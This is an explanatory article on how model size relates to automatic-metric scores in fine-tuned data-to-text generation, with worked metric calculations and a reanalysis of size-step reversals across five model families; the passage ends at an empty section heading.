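# Does a larger language model score higher at turning data into text?

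## Data-to-text tasks, model families and parameter count

Data-to-text generation is the task of writing sentences that express structured input, such as a table, a graph or a list of attributes and values. Its uses include weather forecasts, sports reports and medical diagnostic reports. Most recent systems rely on language models, which developers tend to release in several sizes, measured by the number of learned weights. People use size to choose models and to forecast how later ones will perform, by extending the trend from small models to large ones. A larger model also needs more memory and takes longer to write each sentence. *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation* (Mahapatra and Garain, 2024) compares twelve models on five datasets because this extra computation is hard to justify if added size brings no substantial improvement. The practical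 question is whether the larger of two related models scores higher on such tasks, and how often it scores lower.

### From a graph to a sentence

*The WebNLG Challenge* (Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the task with an example about the astronaut John E. Blaha. The input is a small graph of three facts from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. Each fact is a triple of a subject, a property and an object.

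| Subject | Property | Object |
|---|---|---|
| John E Blaha | birthPlace | San Antonio |
| John E Blaha | birthDate | 1942-08-26 |
| John E Blaha | occupation | fighter pilot |

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a program must first flatten the graph into a string. Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, did this by putting one marker before each subject (the "head"), another before each property (the "relation") and a third before each object (the "tail"). With capitalised words standing for the three markers, the Blaha graph becomes:

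> HEAD John E Blaha RELATION birthPlace TAIL San Antonio HEAD John E Blaha RELATION birthDate TAIL 1942-08-26 HEAD John E Blaha RELATION occupation TAIL fighter pilot

The model should turn this string into a sentence such as "John E Blaha, born in San Antonio on 26 August 1942, worked as a fighter pilot." Blaha's name appears once in the sentence but three times in the input. The property "occupation" becomes the phrase "worked as", and a single "born" covers both his birthplace and his birth date.

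The same data can be worded correctly in several ways, so most datasets supply several human-written texts, called references, for each input. Automatic scores compare the model's output with these references. The dataset card for Hugging Face's *WebNLG* shows three references for a soldier's record. Two use "World War II" and the other uses "the Second World War", which can affect a score based on matching words.

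### The five datasets

Mahapatra and Garain used five datasets that appear repeatedly in comparisons of model size. For each one, the table lists the number of input-text pairs in the original release, the number Mahapatra and Garain counted, and the number of distinct tokens in the inputs, a rough measure of breadth.

| Dataset | Input | Subject matter | Pairs, original release | Pairs, Mahapatra and Garain | Distinct input tokens |
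|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2E | attribute list | restaurants | 50,602 | 36,856 | 125 |
| ViGGO | attribute list | video games | 6,900 | 6,900 | 618 |
| WebNLG | triples | 15 DBpedia categories, later 16 | 25,298 | 38,872 | 7,000 |
| WikiTableText | one table row | open | 13,318 | 13,318 | 29,000 |
| DART | triples | open | 82,191 | 70,524 | 44,000 |

E2E is the narrowest task. In *The E2E Dataset*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2017) described restaurants by three to eight attributes, such as price range and area, and collected about eight reference texts per input from crowd workers. The workers could skip attributes they thought unimportant, and some added details that were not in the input. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) prints an example in which the input describes a pub with cheap English food and the human text adds Tuscan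 beef at £10.50. Novikova and colleagues checked 50 input-text pairs and found omitted or additional content in 40% of them.

Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, later corrected the data by rewriting the inputs to match the human texts, which they left unchanged. The script they used still made some mistakes. They also removed training examples that overlapped the test set, which cut the training texts from 42,061 to 33,525. Mahapatra and Garain's total matches the one listed for this cleaned version in *TabGenie* (Kasner, Garanina and colleagues, 2023), the toolkit that supplied some of their data.

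*ViGGO* (Juraska, Bowden and Walker, 2019) is a smaller and more conversational dataset. Each input has one of nine dialogue acts, such as recommending a game or asking someone to explain an opinion, and up to eight of 14 possible attributes. Each input also has three references, and the creators required each reference to include all of the input's attributes.

In *Table-to-Text* (2018), Bao, Tang and colleagues built WikiTableText by giving annotators one row of a Wikipedia table and asking for a sentence covering at least two of its cells. The annotators chose which cells to use, and each row has only one reference sentence, so a model that picks different cells can write a true sentence that matches the reference poorly.

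Most of DART, which looks like the broadest test, is reused data. Nan, Radev and colleagues (2020), in *DART*, took 27,731 pairs from WebNLG and 42,462 from the cleaned E2E data, which together make up 85% of the dataset. The remaining 11,998 pairs, from Wikipedia tables, supply nearly all the variety. One of their four parts has 2,008 distinct properties, compared with 347 in the WebNLG part and seven in the E2E part. A result that holds on E2E, WebNLG and DART has therefore not been confirmed three times independently.

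The totals also depend on whether one counts texts or inputs. The figure of 38,872 for WebNLG combines the two, since it is the sum of 35,426 training texts, 1,667 development inputs and 1,779 test inputs in the 2020 release.

### Parameters and families

At each step a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Parameters are the numbers in that computation which training adjusts, and the parameter count is how many of them there are. A model family is a group of models that a developer releases under one name, with a shared design and different sizes. Mahapatra and Garain took their twelve models from five families released between 2019 and 2023:

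| Family | Design | Parameter counts |
|---|---|---|
| BART | encoder-decoder | 139 million, 406 million |
| T5 | encoder-decoder | 223 million, 738 million |
| BLOOM | decoder-only | 1.1, 3 and 7 billion |
| OPT | decoder-only | 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion |
| Llama 2 | decoder-only | 7 and 13 billion |

An encoder-decoder model has one part that reads the input and another that writes the output, while a decoder-only model processes both as a single text. None of these models is recent, but Priyanka and colleagues still used T5 as their fine-tuned baseline in October 2026.

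Members of a family usually share their architecture, vocabulary and sources of training text, but differ in the number or width of their layers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that, within a wide range, the balance between depth and width has little effect on prediction error, which partly justifies describing a model by its parameter count alone. However, a developer may also train the members on different amounts of text or tune them differently afterwards, and then a comparison by size is also a comparison of training.

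Some newer families include both dense and mixture-of-experts models. A dense model uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing network that sends each token through only a few of them. Its active parameters, the weights it uses for any one token, are therefore fewer than its total parameters. The total determines how much memory the model needs, while the active count largely determines the computation per token.

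Total and active parameter counts can rank models differently. Among the models that Priyanka and colleagues tested, Nemotron-3-Nano has about 30 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active, and the Granite 4.2 family includes a dense model of 8 billion. Nemotron is nearly four times the size of that Granite model by total count but less than half its size by active count. Rankings can also change within a family. Gemma 4 has dense members of 4 and 31 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts member with 26 billion in total and 4 billion active. The mixture-of-experts model is close to the largest in the family by total count but ties with the smallest by active count.

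### Fine-tuning, prompting and decoding

A model can learn a data-to-text task in two ways. Fine-tuning continues its training on pairs of inputs and reference texts, adjusting its weights to make the references more probable. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged and puts instructions, perhaps with worked examples, before the input. Priyanka and colleagues explained the triple format in their prompt, forbade lists and commentary, and included three solved examples chosen for their similarity to the input graph.

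Full fine-tuning of a large model takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of that by keeping the original weight matrix W fixed and learning a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, and together they hold about 262,000 weights, or 1.6% as many. QLoRA also compresses the fixed weights to about four bits each. The weights of a 13-billion-parameter model then take up roughly 6.5 gigabytes, down from 26 at the usual 16 bits.

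Mahapatra and Garain fully fine-tuned BART and T5, but they used QLoRA, with a learning rate ten times higher, for OPT, BLOOM and Llama 2. Their small and large families therefore differ in training method as well as size. Comparisons within a family do not have this problem, because all the models in a family were trained the same way.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a decoding method uses these probabilities to produce text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial texts, extends them all and returns the most probable complete text it finds. Mahapatra and Garain kept five. Nucleus sampling draws each token at random from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 0.9 and the candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.25,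 0.1 and 0.05, it draws from the first three.

### What the loss scaling law predicts

The expectation that larger models perform better has a quantitative basis in the loss that developers track during training. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over all tokens in a text. Kaplan and colleagues found that it falls as a power law in model size, amount of data and training compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports their exponent for size as about 0.076, so doubling the parameter count multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, a reduction of about 5%.

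In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues proposed a formula with a floor. For a fixed and ample supply of data it reduces to

L(N) = E + A/N^α

where N is the parameter count and A and α are constants fitted to experiments. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) interprets E as the loss of an ideal model, which remains because language is not fully predictable, and the second term as the error from approximating that ideal with only N parameters. The full formula has a further term for limited training data.

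With illustrative values of E = 1.7, A = 400 and α = 0.34, a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 2.05, one with 10 billion has 1.86, and one with 100 billion has 1.77. Each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before. The formula is a fit to observations, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) describes the reason loss follows a power law as still unclear.

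This curve does not give a model's task score. Loss is an average over individual tokens of ordinary text, whereas a data-to-text score is computed on whole outputs, after fine-tuning or prompting and after decoding. Even on a single token, loss can improve while the score gets worse. Suppose the reference continues "John E Blaha" with a comma. A small model gives the comma a probability of 0.40 and "was" 0.35, while a larger model gives them 0.45 and 0.50. The larger model has the lower loss on the comma, 0.80 against 0.92, but greedy decoding now picks "was", which leads to a different sentence from the one in the reference. This adds nothing false to the text, but a score that counts words shared with the reference may well drop.

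The expected gain from choosing the next larger model is also modest. In Mahapatra and Garain's model families, each model has between 1.9 and 3.3 times the parameters of the next smaller one. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent implies that such an increase reduces loss by only about 5 to 9%, so other factors could still have a considerable effect on the score.

### Series, size steps and reversals

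Counting exceptions requires a unit. A series is the set of scores that all sizes of one family get on one dataset by one metric. A size step is the comparison of one model with the next larger one in the same series, and a reversal is a size step in which the larger model scores worse. An invented family with three sizes shows the possible patterns, with higher scores being better:

| Dataset | 1 billion | 3 billion | 10 billion | Pattern |
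|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.45 | two rises, no reversal |
| Films | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.32 | one reversal, non-monotonic |
| Trains | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.44 | two reversals, inverse scaling |

Each row is one series of three model sizes, with two steps between them. The films series is non-monotonic because it rises at one step and falls at the other. The trains series falls at both steps. A sustained decline as models grow is called inverse scaling, but a claim of inverse scaling should be based on more than three sizes.

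Real series look much like the invented ones. On E2E, Mahapatra and Garain's three OPT models scored 0.350, 0.369 and 0.347, from smallest to largest, by BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the reference texts. The drop between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters is a reversal, and it puts the largest model just below the smallest. BLOOM's scores on the same dataset were 0.374, 0.380 and 0.379, which also counts as a reversal, though a drop of 0.001 is unlikely to affect anyone's choice of model. A tally of reversals should therefore include the size of each drop.

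A model family with only two sizes can show the larger model scoring lower, but it can't show whether that drop is a dip or the start of a long decline. Identifying a non-monotonic curve takes at least three sizes. This limits the best-known comparison, by Mahapatra and Garain, which covers five families and five datasets. For each metric, that gives 25 series, one per family and dataset, with 35 steps from one size to the next. Only the ten series from OPT and BLOOM include a third size.

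## How the automatic scores are computed

An automatic metric compares a model's output with human-written references, with the input data or, in a few cases, with both. Mahapatra and Garain scored their twelve models with six metrics. They used BLEU and METEOR to measure readability, BERTScore, MoverScore and PARENT to measure informativeness, and BARTScore to measure faithfulness, the degree to which a text states only what the data support. These labels describe what the metrics are used for more than what they calculate. BLEU, for instance, counts the word sequences that the output shares with the references and doesn't test grammar or ease of reading.

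One example from Priyanka and colleagues is short enough to score by hand. The input is the triple (Austria, language, Austrian German). One of the three references is "In Austria, the language is Austrian German". OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote "Austrian German is a language spoken in Austria", which is accurate and reads well.

### BLEU

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU* (2002), proposed the metric as a quick, cheap substitute for human judges of machine translation. It works on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. A repeated n-gram earns credit no more often than it occurs in any one reference, so a model gains nothing by writing "Austria Austria Austria". The score is

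BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

where n runs from 1 to 4 and each weight wₙ is 1/4, which makes the exponential the geometric mean of the four precisions. BP is the brevity penalty. It equals 1 if the output is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the output. Without it, a model could score well by writing only a safe phrase of four or five words. BLEU runs from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply it by 100.

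Mahapatra and Garain misprint the weight inside the logarithm, as log(wₙpₙ). With the formula as printed, a perfect text would score 1/256. The misprint does not affect their scores, because they calculated them with SacreBLEU, a standard program.

Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the Austrian example gives these counts:

| Length of n-gram | In the output | Also in the reference | Precision | Matches |
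|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | Austrian, German, is, language, in, Austria |
| 2 words | 7 | 2 | 0.29 | "Austrian German", "in Austria" |
| 3 words | 6 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 4 words | 5 | 0 | 0 | none |

The output has eight words and the reference seven, so the brevity penalty is 1. The output starts with the language and ends with the country, while the reference has them the other way round, so none of the longer sequences match. A geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero, so BLEU is 0. Adding the other two references yields one more match, the word "spoken", but the score stays at 0.

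This is why researchers compute BLEU over a whole test set, adding up the matches and totals for all outputs before calculating the precisions. Suppose the test set has one other output, "John E Blaha worked as a fighter pilot", which matches its reference exactly. The pooled precisions are 14/16, 9/14, 6/12 and 5/10, and BLEU is 0.61. Averaging the two sentence scores, 0 and 1, would give 0.50. Pooling stops one paraphrase from reducing the score to zero, but the paraphrase still lowers it. Some programs also smooth the zeros, which makes it possible to score single sentences, but those scores depend on the smoothing method.

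Other software settings also affect the score. If the software distinguishes capital from lowercase letters, "In" no longer matches "in", and the example keeps only five matching words and one matching pair. Priyanka and colleagues got a BLEU of 47.87 for T5-large on DART, where an earlier paper had reported 50.66. They attribute such differences to the evaluation protocol, although they also retrained the model. This gap of nearly three points is larger than most of the gaps between neighbouring model sizes in Mahapatra and Garain's BLEU results, so a comparison of sizes needs scores from a single pipeline.

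### METEOR and other overlap scores

Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, matched single words and treated order separately. Words can match exactly, by stem or as synonyms. From the precision P and the recall R (the share of the reference's words that the output matches), the metric computes

F = 10PR / (R + 9P)

which gives recall much more weight than precision. It then groups the matches into chunks, runs of words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts, and reduces F by a penalty of 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³.

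The Austrian output has six matches, so P is 6/8, R is 6/7 and F is 0.845. The matches form four chunks: "Austrian German", "is", "language" and "in Austria". This makes the penalty 0.148 and the final score 0.72. Mahapatra and Garain print the penalty formula without the cube, which would lower the final score to 0.56.

METEOR penalizes reordering far less than BLEU does, but it takes its synonyms from a fixed dictionary. It cannot match "occupation" with "worked as" or distinguish a harmless unmatched word from a false one.

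Recent comparisons use two related metrics, ROUGE-L and ChrF++. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. In the example, that series has only two words, and the score is 0.27. ChrF++ compares short sequences of characters as well as words, so "Austria" and "Austrian" partly match. The same accurate sentence scores 0, 0.27 or 0.72 depending on the metric, so only scores from the same metric are comparable.

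### BERTScore, MoverScore and BLEURT

BERTScore replaces exact matching with vectors. A language model such as BERT turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, and words with similar uses tend to get similar vectors. The metric measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. For recall, it finds the most similar output word for each reference word and averages the cosines:

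R = (1/|r|) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, gⱼ)

Here rᵢ is a word of the reference, gⱼ is a word of the output, and |r| is the reference's length. Precision is calculated the same way, but over the words of the output. The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R). In the Austrian example, "spoken" has no match under BLEU but can get partial credit here for its similarity to "language".

Words used in similar ways, such as the names of two countries or two dates, can have very similar vectors, so a text that names the wrong one may lose little of its BERTScore. BERTScores also fall in a narrow range. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf, 2026) tested several models on ToTTo, a dataset of tables with highlighted cells. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, reached a BLEU of 4.6 at best, against 22.0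 for LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Their BERTScores were 0.84 and 0.92. In a manual check of 30 of GPT-2's outputs, 40% had drifted off topic or repeated parts of the prompt. So very poor text can still get a BERTScore of 0.84, and a difference of 0.01 may matter more than it seems to.

MoverScore uses similar vectors but matches the two texts as wholes. It treats each text as a set of weights spread over its words or short sequences, with rarer words weighing more, and finds the cheapest way to move one set onto the other:

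distance = min Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ

Cᵢⱼ is the distance between the vectors of items i and j, and Fᵢⱼ is the weight moved between them. Under BERTScore, two copies of "Austria" in an output can both match a single "Austria" in the reference. MoverScore requires all the weight to be moved, so the surplus goes to some other word, which adds to the total distance. Like BERTScore, MoverScore handles similar but wrong names poorly.

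BLEURT is a language model trained on pairs of sentences, some of them rated by people, to predict the rating a person would give. Its accuracy depends on how closely the texts it scores resemble its training data.

### PARENT

Dhingra and colleagues introduced PARENT in 2019 for datasets where the facts in the reference don't match those in the input, a problem called source-reference divergence. In PARENT's precision score, an n-gram in the generated text gets full credit if it occurs in the reference. Otherwise, it can earn partial credit, which in the simplest version is the share of its words that occur in the input.

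In the Austrian example, "German is" does not occur in the reference, but one of its two words, "German", is in the triple, so it counts as 0.5. Applying this rule throughout raises the two-word precision from 0.29 to 0.50, the three-word precision from 0 to 0.39 and the four-word precision from 0 to 0.40. The one-word precision stays at 0.75 because neither "a" nor "spoken" is in the triple. The geometric mean is 0.49, compared with 0 for BLEU.

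Recall has two parts. One measures how much of the reference the output covers, but weights each n-gram by its support in the input, so a model loses little for leaving out a detail that the data lack. The other measures how much of the input itself appears in the output. The metric combines them as

R = R_reference^(1−λ) × R_input^λ

with λ setting the balance, and the final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

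Precision has no matching safeguard. An unsupported phrase still earns full credit if it occurs in the reference, so a model can raise its score by copying an annotator's mistake. PARENT's support test also checks words rather than the relations between them. Priyanka and colleagues give an example with the relation reversed, "A Severed Wasp is the author of Madeleine L'Engle." Every content word in this false sentence comes from the input, which names L'Engle as the author of the book. Conversely, a correct paraphrase such as "worked as" for "occupation" gets no credit from the input.

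### BARTScore

BARTScore gives the output to another language model, BART, and measures how probable that model finds it. For an output y of m tokens and a conditioning text x, it is the average log-probability

(1/m) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Mahapatra and Garain report the exponential of this average, so their scores are small positive numbers, while Priyanka and colleagues report the logarithm, which is negative. More importantly, Mahapatra and Garain conditioned BART on the flattened input data, which makes their metric source-grounded, while Priyanka and colleagues scored outputs against the references, which makes theirs reference-based. The two studies also used different versions of BART.

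The average depends on wording as well as facts. Suppose BART gives the four tokens of a short output probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4. The score, which is the exponential of their average logarithm, is 0.45. If a correct but unusual synonym lowers the third probability to 0.05, the score falls to 0.25. A false statement in common phrasing could score higher than either. Mahapatra and Garain's version of BART was also trained on a collection of paraphrased sentences, which look quite different from flattened tables.

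GPTScore works on the same principle with a larger model, and it can rank texts oddly on graph data. Priyanka and colleagues computed it with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and printed three cases. Two correct sentences scored −3.7 ("Bananaman was broadcast by the BBC") and −5.5, but a longer text that omitted one of its input triples scored −1.5, the best of the three. They chose these cases as illustrations and called the metric inconclusive.

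### Checking the facts

Other metrics test more directly whether one text supports another. Many use natural language inference, in which a trained model predicts whether a statement follows from a text. In *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (2020), Dušek and Kasner used templates to turn each fact into a simple sentence, then ran the test in both directions. The output has probably added something if it does not follow from the facts, and it has probably left out any fact that does not follow from it.

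Mahapatra and Garain returned to the same twelve models in *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (2024), this time with four metrics of this general kind:

- SummaC-Conv splits the output and the supporting text into sentences, runs an inference model on every pair, and uses a small trained network to combine the results.
- AlignScore uses a model trained on several tasks to estimate whether one text supports another. It takes the best-supporting passage for each output sentence and averages over the sentences.
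- QAFactEval generates questions from the output, answers them from the supporting text and compares the answers.
- NEOverlap compares named entities, such as people, places and organisations. An output can pass with the right names and the wrong relation between them.

*Data-QuestEval* (2021) adapts the question-answering approach to tables. It can generate questions from the input table and try to answer them using only the output text, which shows what the text left out.

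These metrics check a model's output against the source data only if they are given that data. Mahapatra and Garain write that the supporting text is the reference, or sometimes the source data, and they describe NEOverlap as a comparison with the reference. A metric that compares output with the reference can penalise a true fact that the annotator left out. Most of the evidence for these metrics comes from tasks other than turning data into text. *TRUE* (2022) tested many metrics on 11 datasets of summaries, dialogue, paraphrases and fact-checking claims, and found that inference and question-answering methods were both strong and caught different errors.

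A newer approach is to ask a large language model a series of yes/no questions. Priyanka and colleagues used three questions for faithfulness: whether the input supports every fact, whether all names and values are correct, and whether the relations are correct. The score is the share of "yes" answers. For coverage, they asked about each triple separately. The Austrian output expresses the only triple in its input, so its coverage should be 1.

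Two language-model judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, were checked against human labels for 220 outputs, half from a fine-tuned T5-large and half from a prompted Nemotron-3-Ultra. T5-large omitted at least one triple in 11 outputs, of which DeepSeek caught 10 and GLM caught 9. It contradicted the data or garbled a name in 10 outputs, some of which may be among those 11, and DeepSeek caught all 10 while GLM caught 8. The judges flagged only one of 12 plausible additions that the data did not support. They can therefore score a fluent text as faithful when it contains an invented detail, and such details were the only faithfulness errors the annotators found in Nemotron's outputs.

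### Agreement with human ratings

*Assessing Semantic Consistency in Data-to-Text Generation* (Huidrom, Lorandi and colleagues, 2025) compared 29 evaluation methods with human ratings. It used 100 outputs from WebNLG 2017 and 100 from a new dataset that none of the methods could have seen in training. Three people rated each output on a three-point scale for how correctly it represented the triples. The researchers computed Pearson's r between each method's scores and the average ratings, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relation and 0 means none. They did this with the original triples and again after replacing separators and underscores with spaces.

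| Method | WebNLG 2017, raw triples | WebNLG 2017, cleaned | New data, raw triples | New data, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three language-model judges, averaged | 0.635 | 0.367 | 0.716 | 0.720 |
| BLEURT | 0.530 | 0.501 | 0.713 | 0.733 |
| BERTScore | 0.421 | 0.441 | 0.572 | 0.670 |
| METEOR | 0.206 | 0.379 | 0.296 | 0.306 |
| BLEU | 0.228 | 0.198 | 0.400 | 0.127 |
| InferSent | 0.372 | 0.379 | −0.148 | −0.022 |
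| Levenshtein distance | −0.044 | −0.062 | −0.384 | −0.400 |

The highest correlations with human ratings were 0.635 on WebNLG, from the three judges, and 0.733 on the new data, from BLEURT. Even these scores account for only 40% and 54% of the variation in the ratings (the squares of the correlations). The worst result was −0.148 for InferSent, an older method of comparing sentence vectors, which tended to give slightly lower scores to texts that people rated higher. The weakest on WebNLG was Levenshtein distance, the number of character edits needed to turn one text into the other. Distance should correlate negatively with quality, but its correlation of −0.044 is close to zero.

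With 100 outputs, the 95% interval around 0.635 runs from roughly 0.50 to 0.74, so the order of the better methods is uncertain. The judges also fell to 0.367 after a trivial clean-up of the triples, which is suspicious. Huidrom and colleagues think that WebNLG was almost certainly in the judges' training data, and that the clean-up made the pairs harder to recognise.

Huidrom and colleagues compared each output with its input triples, whereas studies of model size usually use BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore to compare outputs with reference texts. This difference also limits how far their results apply to such studies. The low figure for BLEU shows that it is poor at checking outputs directly against data, a use its developers never intended. The 29 methods did not include PARENT, MoverScore or BARTScore.

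Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*, tested the more usual reference-based scores by comparing their rankings of six English systems with human rankings. BLEU's ranking agreed better with human ratings of grammar and fluency than with ratings of accuracy, which gives some support to Mahapatra and Garain's "readability" label. BERTScore, which is supposed to measure meaning, ranked the systems exactly as BLEU did. The average rankings of four language-model judges correlated with the human rankings at 0.89 to 0.94. With six systems, 0.94 means that the two rankings differ by one swap of adjacent systems. However, the language models gave much higher scores than people did, and often gave the maximum.

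The raters in that study also scored WebNLG's human-written references, which averaged 5.41 out of 7 for fluency, against 6.29 for the best system, and fell into the lowest group on both accuracy criteria. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that the constraints on the original annotators made the texts less natural. If models now write better than the people who wrote the references, closeness to a reference is a doubtful measure of quality.

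### How a better text can score lower

A larger model can lose points by writing worse, by wording a correct text differently, or by not repeating an error in the references. Suppose the triple is still (Austria, language, Austrian German), but the annotator has written "The official language of Austria is Austrian German". The word "official" is not in the data, and Priyanka and colleagues count exactly this addition as unsupported. A model that leaves the word out can lose points because its text doesn't match the reference.

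| Output | Supported by the input? | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| The official language of Austria is Austrian German | no, adds "official" | 1.00 |
| The official language of Austria is Austrian French | no, also names the wrong language | 0.84 |
| The language of Austria is Austrian German | yes | 0.73 |
| Austrian German is a language spoken in Austria | yes | 0.00 |

Both faithful outputs score below both unfaithful ones. Leaving out "official" breaks several word sequences and triggers the brevity penalty, while naming the wrong language breaks only those that include the last word. Such cases partly average out over a whole test set, but they can affect the total if one model paraphrases more than another or copies the annotators' habits less.

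Merimi and colleagues found that adding five worked examples to LLaDA's prompt raised its BLEU from 11.3 to 22.0 but lowered its inference score, the rate at which an inference model classified its texts as following from the table, from 0.78 to 0.52. The inference score is also automatic and may favour texts that stay close to the table's wording, so part of the fall could reflect style. Even so, the model's size and weights did not change, and BLEU alone would have shown only an improvement.

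## Text-similarity scores in five fine-tuned model families

Mahapatra and Garain's comparison, published in July 2024, still appears to be the most detailed set of similarity scores for fine-tuned models of different sizes. The models are old, but the comparison remains useful because it has so many pairs in which two models from one family were fine-tuned for the same task on the same data.

The researchers trained each of the twelve models separately on each of the five datasets, for three epochs (passes through the training data). They used a 256-token length limit for every model and the same learning rate for all models in a family. They don't describe searching for the best settings at each size, so some models may have been trained with settings better suited to a smaller model in the same family.

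The scores below come from five of their six metrics. The sixth, BARTScore, often gave larger models lower scores. *Exponential Scaling of Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation with Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Mahapatra, Roy and Garain, 2025) followed up on that question of factual accuracy.

### The BLEU scores

In this table, ↓ marks a score below that of the next smaller model in the family, and = marks a tie with it.

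| Model | E2E | ViGGO | WikiTableText | DART | WebNLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 0.399 | 0.281 | 0.421 | 0.423 | 0.481 |
| BART-large | 0.403 | 0.283 | 0.419 ↓ | 0.413 ↓ | 0.503 |
| T5-base | 0.398 | 0.268 | 0.408 | 0.461 | 0.527 |
| T5-large | 0.411 | 0.302 | 0.431 | 0.479 | 0.546 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.350 | 0.262 | 0.421 | 0.441 | 0.521 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.369 | 0.269 | 0.426 | 0.448 | 0.538 |
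| OPT-13B | 0.347 ↓ | 0.269 = | 0.412 ↓ | 0.463 | 0.549 |
| BLOOM-1.1B | 0.374 | 0.255 | 0.411 | 0.437 | 0.491 |
| BLOOM-3B | 0.380 | 0.260 | 0.396 ↓ | 0.446 | 0.520 |
| BLOOM-7B | 0.379 ↓ | 0.274 | 0.423 | 0.444 ↓ | 0.530 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.419 | 0.248 | 0.436 | 0.494 | 0.532 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.408 ↓ | 0.288 | 0.451 | 0.510 | 0.563 |

In the scores Mahapatra and Garain published, the larger model scores higher at 26 of the 35 size steps, lower at 8 and the same at 1. They did not count these reversals themselves.

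The eight falls average about 0.01, or one point on the 0 to 100 scale, and the 26 rises average 0.016. Three of the falls are 0.002 or less, so a second training run could easily reverse them. The other five are at least 0.010. The largest, OPT's fall of 0.022 on E2E, is bigger than 19 of the 26 rises.

Five of the ten three-size series are non-monotonic. OPT peaks at 6.7 billion parameters on both E2E and WikiTableText, and BLOOM peaks at 3 billion on E2E and DART. On WikiTableText, BLOOM falls from 0.411 to 0.396 at the middle size, then rises to 0.423 at the largest. No family's BLEU falls at two consecutive size increases.

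Someone choosing a model is still more likely to get a higher BLEU score from a larger one. The largest member of the family has the best score, alone or tied, in 18 of the 25 series, and it beats the smallest member in 20.

### The other four metrics

Counting the same way for each metric gives 40 falls in 175 steps, or 23%. The last column covers the ten series from OPT and BLOOM that have three sizes each.

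| Metric | Rises | Ties | Falls | Average rise | Average fall | Non-monotonic series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 26 | 1 | 8 | 0.016 | 0.010 | 5 of 10 |
| METEOR | 27 | 1 | 7 | 0.009 | 0.006 | 6 of 10 |
| BERTScore | 23 | 5 | 7 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 6 of 10 |
| MoverScore | 25 | 4 | 6 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 4 of 10 |
| PARENT | 22 | 1 | 12 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 6 of 10 |
| All five | 123 | 12 | 40 | | | 27 of 50 |

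The original omits the decimal point from one MoverScore value ("0676"), which must be 0.676. The averages are comparable only within a row, since the BERTScores, for example, all lie between 0.874 and 0.938.

The 175 steps are not 175 independent tests. All five metrics scored the same outputs, so there are only 35 pairs of models behind them, and a weak set of outputs tends to lose points on several metrics at once. Grouping the results by pair shows how far the metrics agree:

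| Result for the larger model | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Higher on all five metrics | 15 |
| Higher on some, tied on the rest | 5 |
| Higher on some, lower on others | 9 |
| Lower on at least four, higher on none | 6 |

The six pairs in the last row, 17% of all pairs, account for 27 of the 40 falls. All five scores fall for OPT from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters on both E2E and WikiTableText, and for BLOOM from 1.1 to 3 billion on WikiTableText. Four scores fall and the fifth is tied for BART on WikiTableText, BLOOM from 3 to 7 billion on E2E, and Llama 2 on E2E. These six are the most convincing reversals in the study because the larger model doesn't score higher on any metric.

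The remaining 13 falls occur in nine pairs on which the metrics disagree, and five of the falls are in PARENT alone. On E2E, for example, BART-large scores higher than BART-base in BLEU and METEOR but lower in PARENT (0.600 against 0.613). Because PARENT also rewards use of the input, it can fall when a model moves closer to the annotators' wording but uses less of the data. The scores can't show whether that happened here. The only series that falls at both steps is OPT's PARENT score on WikiTableText, which goes from 0.510 to 0.507 to 0.499.

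### Where the reversals occur

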